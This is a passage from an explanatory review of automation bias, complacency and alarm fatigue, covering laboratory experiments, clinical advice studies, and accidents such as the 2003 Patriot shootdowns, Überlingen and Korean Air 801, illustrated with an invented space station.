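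The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid did not announce the tenth and thirteenth, and it misdiagnosed the last. Among participants who had heard only the warning, 80% failed to respond to the first unannounced fault before a reading passed its outermost limit, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The groups were small, so this was about eight people compared with two. The practised group had also been opening more readings while the aid had nothing to announce, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

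The difference had almost disappeared by the second silent fault, when 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group failed to respond. Missing one fault during the test had apparently had about the same effect as the training. On a real station the first missed leak may kill the crew, so for people whose alarm has never failed, 80% is more relevant than an average over both faults. That figure is uncertain because it comes from about ten people.

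Practice with missed faults did not make participants less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, as nearly equal shares of the two groups followed it. Bahner and colleagues compare this with a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that exposed participants to false diagnoses during practice instead. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often when the aid gave no alarm. On the station, a crew that had experienced a false leak alarm might examine the next alarm carefully and still sleep through a slow leak that triggered no alarm. Training would have to include both a false diagnosis and a missed fault to affect both compliance and reliance.

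Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that training with the right kind of failure reduced complacency towards an aid's diagnoses, but they did not conclude that it would remove the problem. They also tested participants soon after the practice. These experiments cannot show how much of the effect would remain for an astronaut, who might train with a faulty alarm months before launch and then live with a reliable one for half a year.

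### Adding an unaided group

Bahner and colleagues tested nobody without the aid, so some of the 74% may simply have found the last fault hard to diagnose. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested 56 engineering students, 14 of whom worked without the aid throughout the main part of the experiment. The other 42 used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the work they did for the operator. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

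Eighteen of the 42 aided participants (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three versions of the aid. Only one of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault. This suggests the fault was not especially hard to diagnose, so most of the aided participants' errors must have come from the aid's advice.

Manzey and colleagues also found that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, whereas most of those who made the error in the 2008 experiments had not checked fully. Mouse clicks can show that a reading was on the screen, but not that the person took it in. The time spent on each reading was more informative. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the aid was wrong than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

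In the same experiment, aided participants were right almost every time on the 18 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, while the unaided group averaged 91%. Over all 19 faults, people made about 0.4 wrong repairs each with the aid and 1.7 without it. If aided participants had kept accepting 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have had to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it. They would probably have become more suspicious long before then, as the warned group did after a single silent fault. These error counts also don't measure how harmful each error is. If the aid fails mainly on unfamiliar faults, and those are the dangerous ones, it could reduce the number of errors and still make the crew less safe.

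### The size of the effect

Four comparisons allow a rough estimate of how many errors the aid added at the moments when it failed.

| Experiment | What the aid did | Wrong with the aid | Wrong without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Stayed silent on an event | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| Skitka, students | Gave a false directive | 65% | About 0%, by subtraction | About 65 points |
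| Mosier and co-workers (1992), pilots | Named the wrong engine | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Manzey and colleagues, students | Gave a wrong diagnosis | 43% | 7% | 36 points |

The percentages measure different things. Skitka averaged over six failures per person, so her figures include people who had already caught the aid in a mistake. The engine-fire and AutoCAMS figures give the share of people who erred at one particular failure. Each row also describes only one task, and the two AutoCAMS experiments from 2008 show how much the rate can vary between versions of the same simulation.

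The automated aids in these experiments failed far more often than a life-critical alarm should. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events within about an hour. People can learn from failures that frequent, but a crew whose alarm has worked for years has no such chance, which suggests that the laboratory error rates could be too low. Real danger might reduce errors if it makes people check more carefully. The net effect is hard to measure because nobody can ethically send a crew a false evacuation order as a test.

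The experiments also gave participants unusually good evidence for catching the automation's errors. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always accurate, which a station crew cannot know, and AutoCAMS participants could usually tell whether the automation was right by opening the relevant readings. The percentages therefore measure how often people neglect decisive evidence. They cannot be used to estimate how often a crew misjudges an alarm when the evidence is mixed and even the right response may be in dispute.

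All four comparisons, from 1992 to 2012, involved conventional automation or simulated aids with planned failures. They cannot show whether operators would find a learned model's errors as easily as they find a gauge in the red.

### Clinicians who change a correct answer

Medical researchers often measure automation bias by having the same clinician judge a case twice, first alone and then after seeing the system's advice. If a correct first answer becomes wrong after bad advice, they call the case a negative consultation.

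*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 review by Goddard and her co-authors proposed this measure and found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. These rates may not be directly comparable with the differences of 36 points or more in the table, because the two kinds of figure can have different denominators. Suppose clinicians start with the right answer in every case, a system gives bad advice in one case out of five, and the clinicians follow that bad advice a third of the time. They would switch to a wrong answer in about 7% of all cases, but in 33% of the cases with bad advice. People who have already committed to an answer may also resist advice more than people who see the system's answer first, as a crew does when an alarm wakes it.

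Rosbach and colleagues, citing a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, report a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. If that is a relative increase, clinicians who would err in 20 of 100 cases on their own would err in about 25 with wrong advice. The estimate combines tasks as different as interpreting electrocardiograms and giving drugs, so it may not describe any one of them well and is a poor basis for predicting how a station crew would respond to a leak alarm.

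Jovchevski and colleagues report that Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias even in people with a single task, including radiologists looking for cancer. This answers one doubt about the laboratory work. Skitka's students also had a joystick to manage and the AutoCAMS participants had readings to record, so their errors might have come only from divided attention. Clearing away a crew's other duties during an alarm may therefore help without removing the bias.

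The five studies of negative consultations that Rosbach and colleagues list from Goddard's review appeared between 1999 and 2006, well before current AI. In 2026, they applied the same measure to AI advice, with 28 pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in images. They found a negative consultation rate of about 7%, which is within Goddard's range, but it comes from one task and a small group.

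When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it. Rosbach and colleagues give the usual formula, known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

Suppose the crew member on the invented station judges from the gauge that pressure is falling by 0.2 millimetres per minute, the computer's estimate is 1.2, and she settles on 0.7. She has moved halfway toward the computer's figure, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the computer, and 1 that she adopted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about a half is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, and that people in earlier research moved only about 30% of the way on average. Whether her 0.5 shows automation bias depends on how accurate the two instruments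 are. It would be too high if the computer's sensor had drifted, and too low if the sensor was sound and the gauge was too coarse to show a slow leak.

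## Why do people defer to warnings, and when do they start ignoring them?

People learn how far to trust an alarm from what happens when they check it and when they don't. If the system is reliable, nearly every check confirms its output, so checking starts to seem unnecessary. If false alarms are common, people learn that responding is usually a waste of effort. The same system can produce both reactions if it stays silent for months at a time and most of its alarms are false.

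### How a good record reduces checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency and automation bias with one model, in which both depend on where people direct their attention. Suppose that in her first week on the invented station, the crew member compares the computer's pressure reading with the gauge every day, and the two always agree. She comes to trust the computer more, so she starts checking the gauge only once a week to make time for her experiments. Skipping a check seldom has bad consequences, so each skipped check makes the next easier to justify.

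A failure that she notices has the opposite effect, but she will notice fewer failures as she checks less. If the sensor drifts for one day every three months, she will catch every episode by checking daily, but only about one in seven by checking weekly. The sensor will then seem more reliable to her than it did in her first week, although it hasn't changed.

People seem to defer more to automation when its reliability is constant than when it varies. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people an automated monitor whose reliability either stayed constant or alternated between high and low. People with the constant system detected far fewer of its failures, but only when they were also doing other tasks.

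Experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, only partly support the model. Manzey and colleagues found that students with a reliable aid opened fewer readings over two hours, but they dropped only readings that were useful but not essential. They still opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. However, all of them had been warned that the aid could fail, and two hours is short compared with a six-month mission. In a second experiment, failures of the aid had stronger effects than a run of correct outputs.

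Users could develop the same habit with a learned model, because the habit depends on their experience of the outputs and not on how the system produces them.

### Three ways to miss contrary evidence

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways that people come to accept a wrong diagnosis. On the station, the crew member might never look at the gauge. She might look without taking in the reading, as people sometimes glance at a watch and a moment later can't say what time it is. Or she might read the gauge correctly and decide that the computer must be right.

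The second route is hard to tell from the third. Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues had opened every reading they needed. Their short viewing times suggest inattention, but someone who had already decided to trust the aid might also look only briefly. Asking people afterwards may not resolve this. In the 1998 study of glass-cockpit pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that were not there.

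Researchers also disagree about the cause. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one account in which people follow automated cues to save mental effort, and another in which they trust the system more than its capabilities warrant. Work by Skitka and her colleagues suggests each may be right in different circumstances. When the contrary evidence was easy to see, believing that the computer had better judgement strongly predicted whether people followed its wrong advice. In a later study, that belief was only weakly related to these commission errors. The researchers argued that attention and effort matter more when the evidence is harder to obtain.

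### Workload and time pressure

According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. But people with a single task also follow wrong advice, so competing tasks cannot be the only cause. People also check less when checking takes more effort. In AutoCAMS, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to intervene in the system as well as read it.

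Time pressure has less consistent effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and co-workers in which people depended more on automation when short of time, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. In the Rosbach team's own experiment with pathologists, time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent.

Someone in a hurry may accept advice to avoid judging the situation herself, or ignore it because reading it takes time. Rieger and Manzey found that a decision aid could reduce the harm that time pressure did to people's decisions, but only if its advice came after their own assessment. Even then, people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone would have done. Alarms usually come before people have made their own assessment, since they are often the first sign of trouble, so a crew woken by one may not get the same benefit.

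Relying more on an automated aid under time pressure can be reasonable. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, a person combining two independent readings should weight each in proportion to its d′, which measures how well it separates a hazard from its absence. Suppose a crew member and a computer each have a d′ of 1 when she has time to study the instruments, so they deserve equal weight. If haste lowers hers to 0.5, the computer deserves twice as much weight as her own judgement. She will then follow more of its errors but make fewer errors overall than if she had kept the weights equal. Researchers can't distinguish this adjustment from automation bias if they record only how often people agree with an aid.

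### Sleep loss

In one AutoCAMS experiment, people checked diagnoses more thoroughly when they were tired. The researchers tested 32 engineering students once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night the students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and they took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

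Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 16 students who had that session by day, 7 followed the diagnosis, compared with 1 of the 16 who had it at night. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (about 4%, by Fisher's exact test), although the groups were small.

The students seem to have compensated for their sleepiness by taking more care with the most important task. They also found that the work took more effort at night, and they responded more slowly to a secondary task. When students whose aid had carried out repairs for them had to return to manual work, they had more trouble at night than during the day.

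These students had stayed awake to work and had been handling faults for more than two hours when the aid failed. A crew member woken from deep sleep by an alarm has had no time to compensate in this way. One night without sleep is also a poor guide to how people behave after weeks of short nights.

### Aids that diagnose and aids that act

The three aids that Manzey and colleagues compared automated different amounts of the work. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed actions to take, and the most automated also carried out those actions if the student approved. Students with the most automated aid ordered the correct repair in about 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for the other two groups. They also spent less time verifying diagnoses than students with the simplest aid, and on the hardest faults they tended to skip the trial interventions.

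Yet they were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis, although with only 14 students per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. After the researchers took the aids away, students who had used the two simpler aids controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse.

Other experiments have found a clearer effect on errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response. They often followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft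 contradicted it.

In a 2002 study by Lorenz and co-workers, by contrast, people checked diagnoses more carefully when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. This may be simply because the aid gave them a fixed interval in which to object, which set aside time for checking.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined data from 18 experiments. Routine performance improved as systems took over more of the work. When automation failed, the harm to performance was clearest if the system had been selecting actions as well as analysing information. On the station, that is the difference between a message identifying a leak and an instruction to leave.

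### Experience, accountability and crewmates

Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and co-workers, reported by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. But in the 1998 study of pilots, the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. One possible explanation is that experience includes both knowledge of the task, which helps a person recognise an implausible diagnosis, and years with a reliable system, which give them less reason to look for one.

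Lee and Moray found in 1992 that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves (cited by Rosbach and colleagues). A confident veteran may therefore resist bad advice, but will also resist good advice if the confidence is misplaced.

Accountability can reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The pilot result is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. What people are accountable for also matters, because a commander who expects blame for evacuating unnecessarily has a reason to delay when a warning may be real.

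A second crew member helps only if the two people's errors are at least partly independent. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, participants missed about 31% of unannounced events whether or not they had a partner. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The lack of improvement suggests that the same things distracted both members of a pair, or that each left the checking to the other.

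### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it doesn't. The distinction implies that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people experience them when the alarm sounds, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they show that a problem can occur without an alarm. After ten false leak alarms, a station crew would respond less readily to the next one but sleep as soundly as before. A crew that had found a leak without an alarm would start watching the gauge, but would still run for the docked spacecraft when the alarm sounded.

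*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* supports the first half of that prediction. Student pilots did a task that resembled flying while a display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied less and did better at the flying task. On Meyer's account, they may have improved because a system that alerts readily misses few conflicts, so they could rely on it to watch the traffic while it was silent. But they may also have flown better because they interrupted the flying task less often to respond to alerts, and flying performance alone can't show which explanation is right.

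Dixon, Wickens and McCarley challenged the neat division between compliance and reliance in 2007. Their 32 students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an imperfect alarm. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, as Meyer had predicted, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. People may notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to regard the whole system as poor. If so, engineers who lower a threshold to catch more leaks could make the crew less willing to trust the alarm when it is silent, even though it would miss fewer leaks.

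Some loss of compliance is reasonable when most alarms are false, but people don't necessarily adjust by the right amount. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that most people responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, which psychologists call probability matching. Only 9% of the invented station's alarms were real, so a crew that matched this rate would respond to about one alarm in eleven, whether the response was to shelter or to abandon the station. It should instead shelter every time, because sheltering unnecessarily does little harm, and never abandon the station on the alarm alone.

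### Conflict alerts and hospital monitors

Air traffic controllers in one study showed no sign of the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close, based on a computer's projection of their paths. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to fewer of the true ones or respond later, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

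The study is valuable because the controllers were handling real traffic. But it compared only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways, and a modest effect could be hard to detect among so few. The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and could often see a conflict developing, so losing trust in the alert would have mattered less than it would for someone who learns of a hazard only from the alarm. About half the alerts were real, a much better record than some alarms have.

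The proportion of false or nuisance alerts varies widely even within air traffic control. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route facilities were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they can't show how often controllers wrongly ignored an alert. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace to be false. At that rate a controller would meet a real one about twice a year, so the reassuring result from the five facilities may not apply there.

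Hospital staff work under similar conditions. Bedside monitors typically sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a fixed limit, and most of these alarms need no action. Clinicians use the term alarm fatigue for the slower or weaker response that can follow, and often also for the strain of constant noise. Bonafide and co-workers filmed nurses in a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that about 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when more of these alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

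That pattern looks like a cry-wolf effect, though busy periods may bring both more alarms and more work, which could have caused some of the delay. A later study by the same group (2017) suggests that the nurses were also using judgement. They took about ten minutes to respond to a typical alarm but only about one minute when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues, perhaps because they had not yet learned how seldom the alarms mattered.

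A controller watching the radar can see the situation without the alarm and judge an alert almost at once, whereas a nurse in another room has to walk to the patient. An astronaut could be in either position, depending on whether they are at the pressure display or asleep in another module. None of these alerts appears to have come from a learned model. An AI system that reduced false alarms might restore some compliance, but users would first have to learn from experience that false alarms had become less common.

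### Trusting silence while ignoring alarms

The same experience can lead an operator both to trust an alarm's silence too much and to respond too little when it sounds. Suppose the leak alarm on the invented station sounds falsely once every two weeks. During a six-month stay, the crew member will hear about 13 false alarms and sleep through about 180 quiet nights. If a real leak occurs on 1 day in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that none will occur during her stay, in which case every alarm she hears will be false and she will never be wrong to trust the silence.

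The false alarms are evidence about the alarm's predictive value, but the quiet nights are almost no evidence about its miss rate, because an alarm that could not detect leaks would also have been silent on nights without one. If she treats the quiet nights as proof that the alarm works, she will rely too much on its silence, while the false alarms make her slower to comply when it sounds. She expects no leak whether or not the alarm sounds, and she is right on nearly every day.

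She may also defer to the computer's diagnosis while ignoring its alarm. If the screen also shows "probable sensor fault", which is what 13 false alarms have led her to expect, she may go back to sleep without reading the gauge.

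## What have accidents and near misses on Earth shown?

Accident investigations, unlike laboratory experiments, can examine experienced operators in real danger, using systems that had mostly worked for years. But they have no comparison group, because nobody can repeat a fatal flight without the warning system. To judge whether automation bias caused an accident, investigators have to establish what the system indicated, what contrary evidence the operators could have used in the time they had, and who could overrule the system. If the operators had no usable contrary evidence, the cause probably lies in the software, the training or the procedure. The systems in the cases below appear to have followed rules that engineers programmed, so none directly tests how people respond to a learned model.

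### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards it. The crew received no reply through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its rules of engagement let it fire in self-defence. It fired and destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending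 to its base, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The missing IFF reply was not an independent check, though it may have looked like confirmation, because Patriot's computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. That fault therefore led to both the classification and its apparent confirmation.

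The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also found the Tornado would probably have been reclassified if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the crew could not have known that, and if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

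The board listed eight contributory factors. One was that engineers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. Another was that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry stressed the IFF failure and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures. If automation bias contributed, it came mostly from the doctrine. The crew trusted the classification because the Army had taught it to trust the system, and because it had no good evidence that the classification was wrong.

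The people who wrote the doctrine did have such evidence in the base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootdowns. Whoever sets the classification criteria can do this calculation, though a crew with a minute to act cannot. Firing also can't be undone, so it needs much stronger evidence than a precaution such as taking shelter.

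Before the second shootdown, in April, commanders had tried to add a human check. They told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before it fired. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, describes what went wrong in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18.

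Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew it was engaging an aircraft, since the track on the screen was false. On either account, several groups reached the same wrong conclusion, but their agreement was strong evidence only if they had used separate data.

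The design of the controls explains this case better than automation bias does. The director believed the track enough to prepare for it, which was reasonable when a missile appeared to be on its way. The launch followed because he had forgotten, or never knew, what "ready" would do in automatic mode. A more sceptical director who gave the same order, intending to check the track next, would also have caused a launch.

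The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical, so the order effectively took Patriot out of action. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, but if one had, the precaution against false alarms might have caused a catastrophic miss.

### Patriot and Aegis

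Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use the mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army considered Patriot a success against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. Patriot officers also trained mainly for ballistic missiles in the twelve years after the war, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

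The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as the US Army's Patriot. Both can identify tracks automatically, pick out threats for an operator to engage, or fire without human action unless someone intervenes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the Navy and Army differed greatly in how far they taught operators to defer to the system.

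| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine preferred decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the system's classification | Several sailors took part, and could identify tracks by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Critics faulted it for "rote drills" | A 1991 manual warned that IFF might be malfunctioning |
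| Lethal error | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the Patriot incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The mode alone therefore doesn't determine how much people defer. Hawley similarly calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

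The comparison is limited because Patriot units on land and Aegis ships at sea differ in their threats and crews as well as their doctrine. The same 1991 Navy manual also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come, which is close to what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

Greater human control did not prevent the Navy's worst error with Aegis. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The crew would have done better to rely on the system. Stress and the expectation of an attack seem to explain the mistake better than automation bias does.

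An Aegis crew made another such error in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. One jet's crew ejected before a missile reached it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

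IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing for weeks. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators blamed distraction and an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Crew members also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. An unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier would therefore look hostile, even though no instrument had shown that it was.

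This case is closer to complacency than the Tornado case. Crew members had seen IFF fail often enough to justify checking it before relying on a missing reply. But the failures were not properly reported up the chain of command, and the software fault behind some of them affected other ships. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier group.

People were slow to act on contrary evidence even when it came by voice. Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a radio call of "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser's captain had the authority to stop the engagement but lacked an accurate picture of what was happening.

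### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signalled the launch of an American intercontinental missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites' sensors as the flames of missile engines.

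In later interviews, Petrov said he disbelieved the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and partly because he knew the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service. He also cited the fact that ground radar showed no missiles. But radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of detections was weak evidence at first and became convincing only after enough time had passed for real missiles to appear.

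Petrov's first reason for doubting the warning was his judgement of how the United States would attack, rather than a reading from another instrument. If it would attack only in force, a warning of just five missiles was far less likely in a real attack than in a malfunction. An officer who thought an attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders would have had much less reason to doubt the warning. Petrov said he had not been certain.

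General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described the false alarm in the 1990s and confirmed Petrov's part in it. But the Soviet investigation does not appear to be public, and the account of what Petrov was thinking comes almost entirely from interviews he gave years later. Like the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues questioned, he may have misremembered the cues he used.

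Petrov also could not have launched a counterattack himself. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the political leadership, and Russian officials have since said that no single person or system could trigger a launch. Those officials had an interest in presenting their safeguards as sound, and what would have happened if he had called the warning real is still uncertain. The case does show that a person can resist a false alarm from faulty software when he has reasons from outside the system to doubt it and a duty to judge it.

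### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were at the same altitude on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without the air traffic controller. The systems on the two aircraft exchange data directly and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain kept descending, and the controller repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

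The Tupolev's crew had the authority to refuse either instruction, but they had seconds to choose and no easy way to tell which was better. A controller normally sees more of the traffic than a pilot does, but the pilots didn't know that this one was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, or that maintenance had disabled part of his collision-warning system and his main telephone lines.

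In its 2004 report, Germany's air accident investigation bureau listed the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending among the immediate causes of the accident. It also found that the international rules and the operators' manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, so the crew's decision reflected the manual's guidance at least as much as distrust of automation.

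The two crews' decisions have to be judged together. If both had followed their TCAS instructions, the aircraft would have moved apart. They might also have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, as the controller expected. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. Independent judgement is normally a safeguard, but here each crew's safety depended on the other responding as TCAS predicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it.

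### Korean Air 801, 1997

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, was approaching Guam at night in rain when it flew into a hill about three miles short of the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a system at Guam, called Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, that should have alerted the controller. It compared an aircraft's altitude on radar with the height of the ground below. But it had produced so many nuisance alerts that the FAA had switched it off for nearly all the airspace around the airport. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2000 that the system would otherwise have sounded about a minute before the crash, early enough for the controller to warn the crew. With the alarm off, it would have missed every low aircraft over that hill, so its silence was no evidence that an aircraft was high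 enough. In effect, the FAA had ignored the false alarms as a tired operator might, but permanently and for every flight.

The pilots had other evidence. They had been told that the glide slope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, yet the captain seemed unsure whether it was working. Their altimeters and charts showed that they were descending too early. The aircraft's own ground-proximity system gave callouts in the last half-minute, but the captain began to climb only seconds before impact.

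The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's poorly prepared and poorly flown approach and to the other two crew members' failure to challenge it effectively. It listed fatigue, inadequate training and the FAA's inhibition of the altitude warning as contributing factors. Automation bias explains little of this. The warning would have gone to the controller, not the pilots, and there is no sign that its absence reassured them. It might have reassured the controller, but a missing alert can also leave a busy person looking elsewhere. It is hard to classify his part as an omission error without knowing what he was looking at and what he thought the lack of an alert meant.

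### Diagnosing bias after an accident

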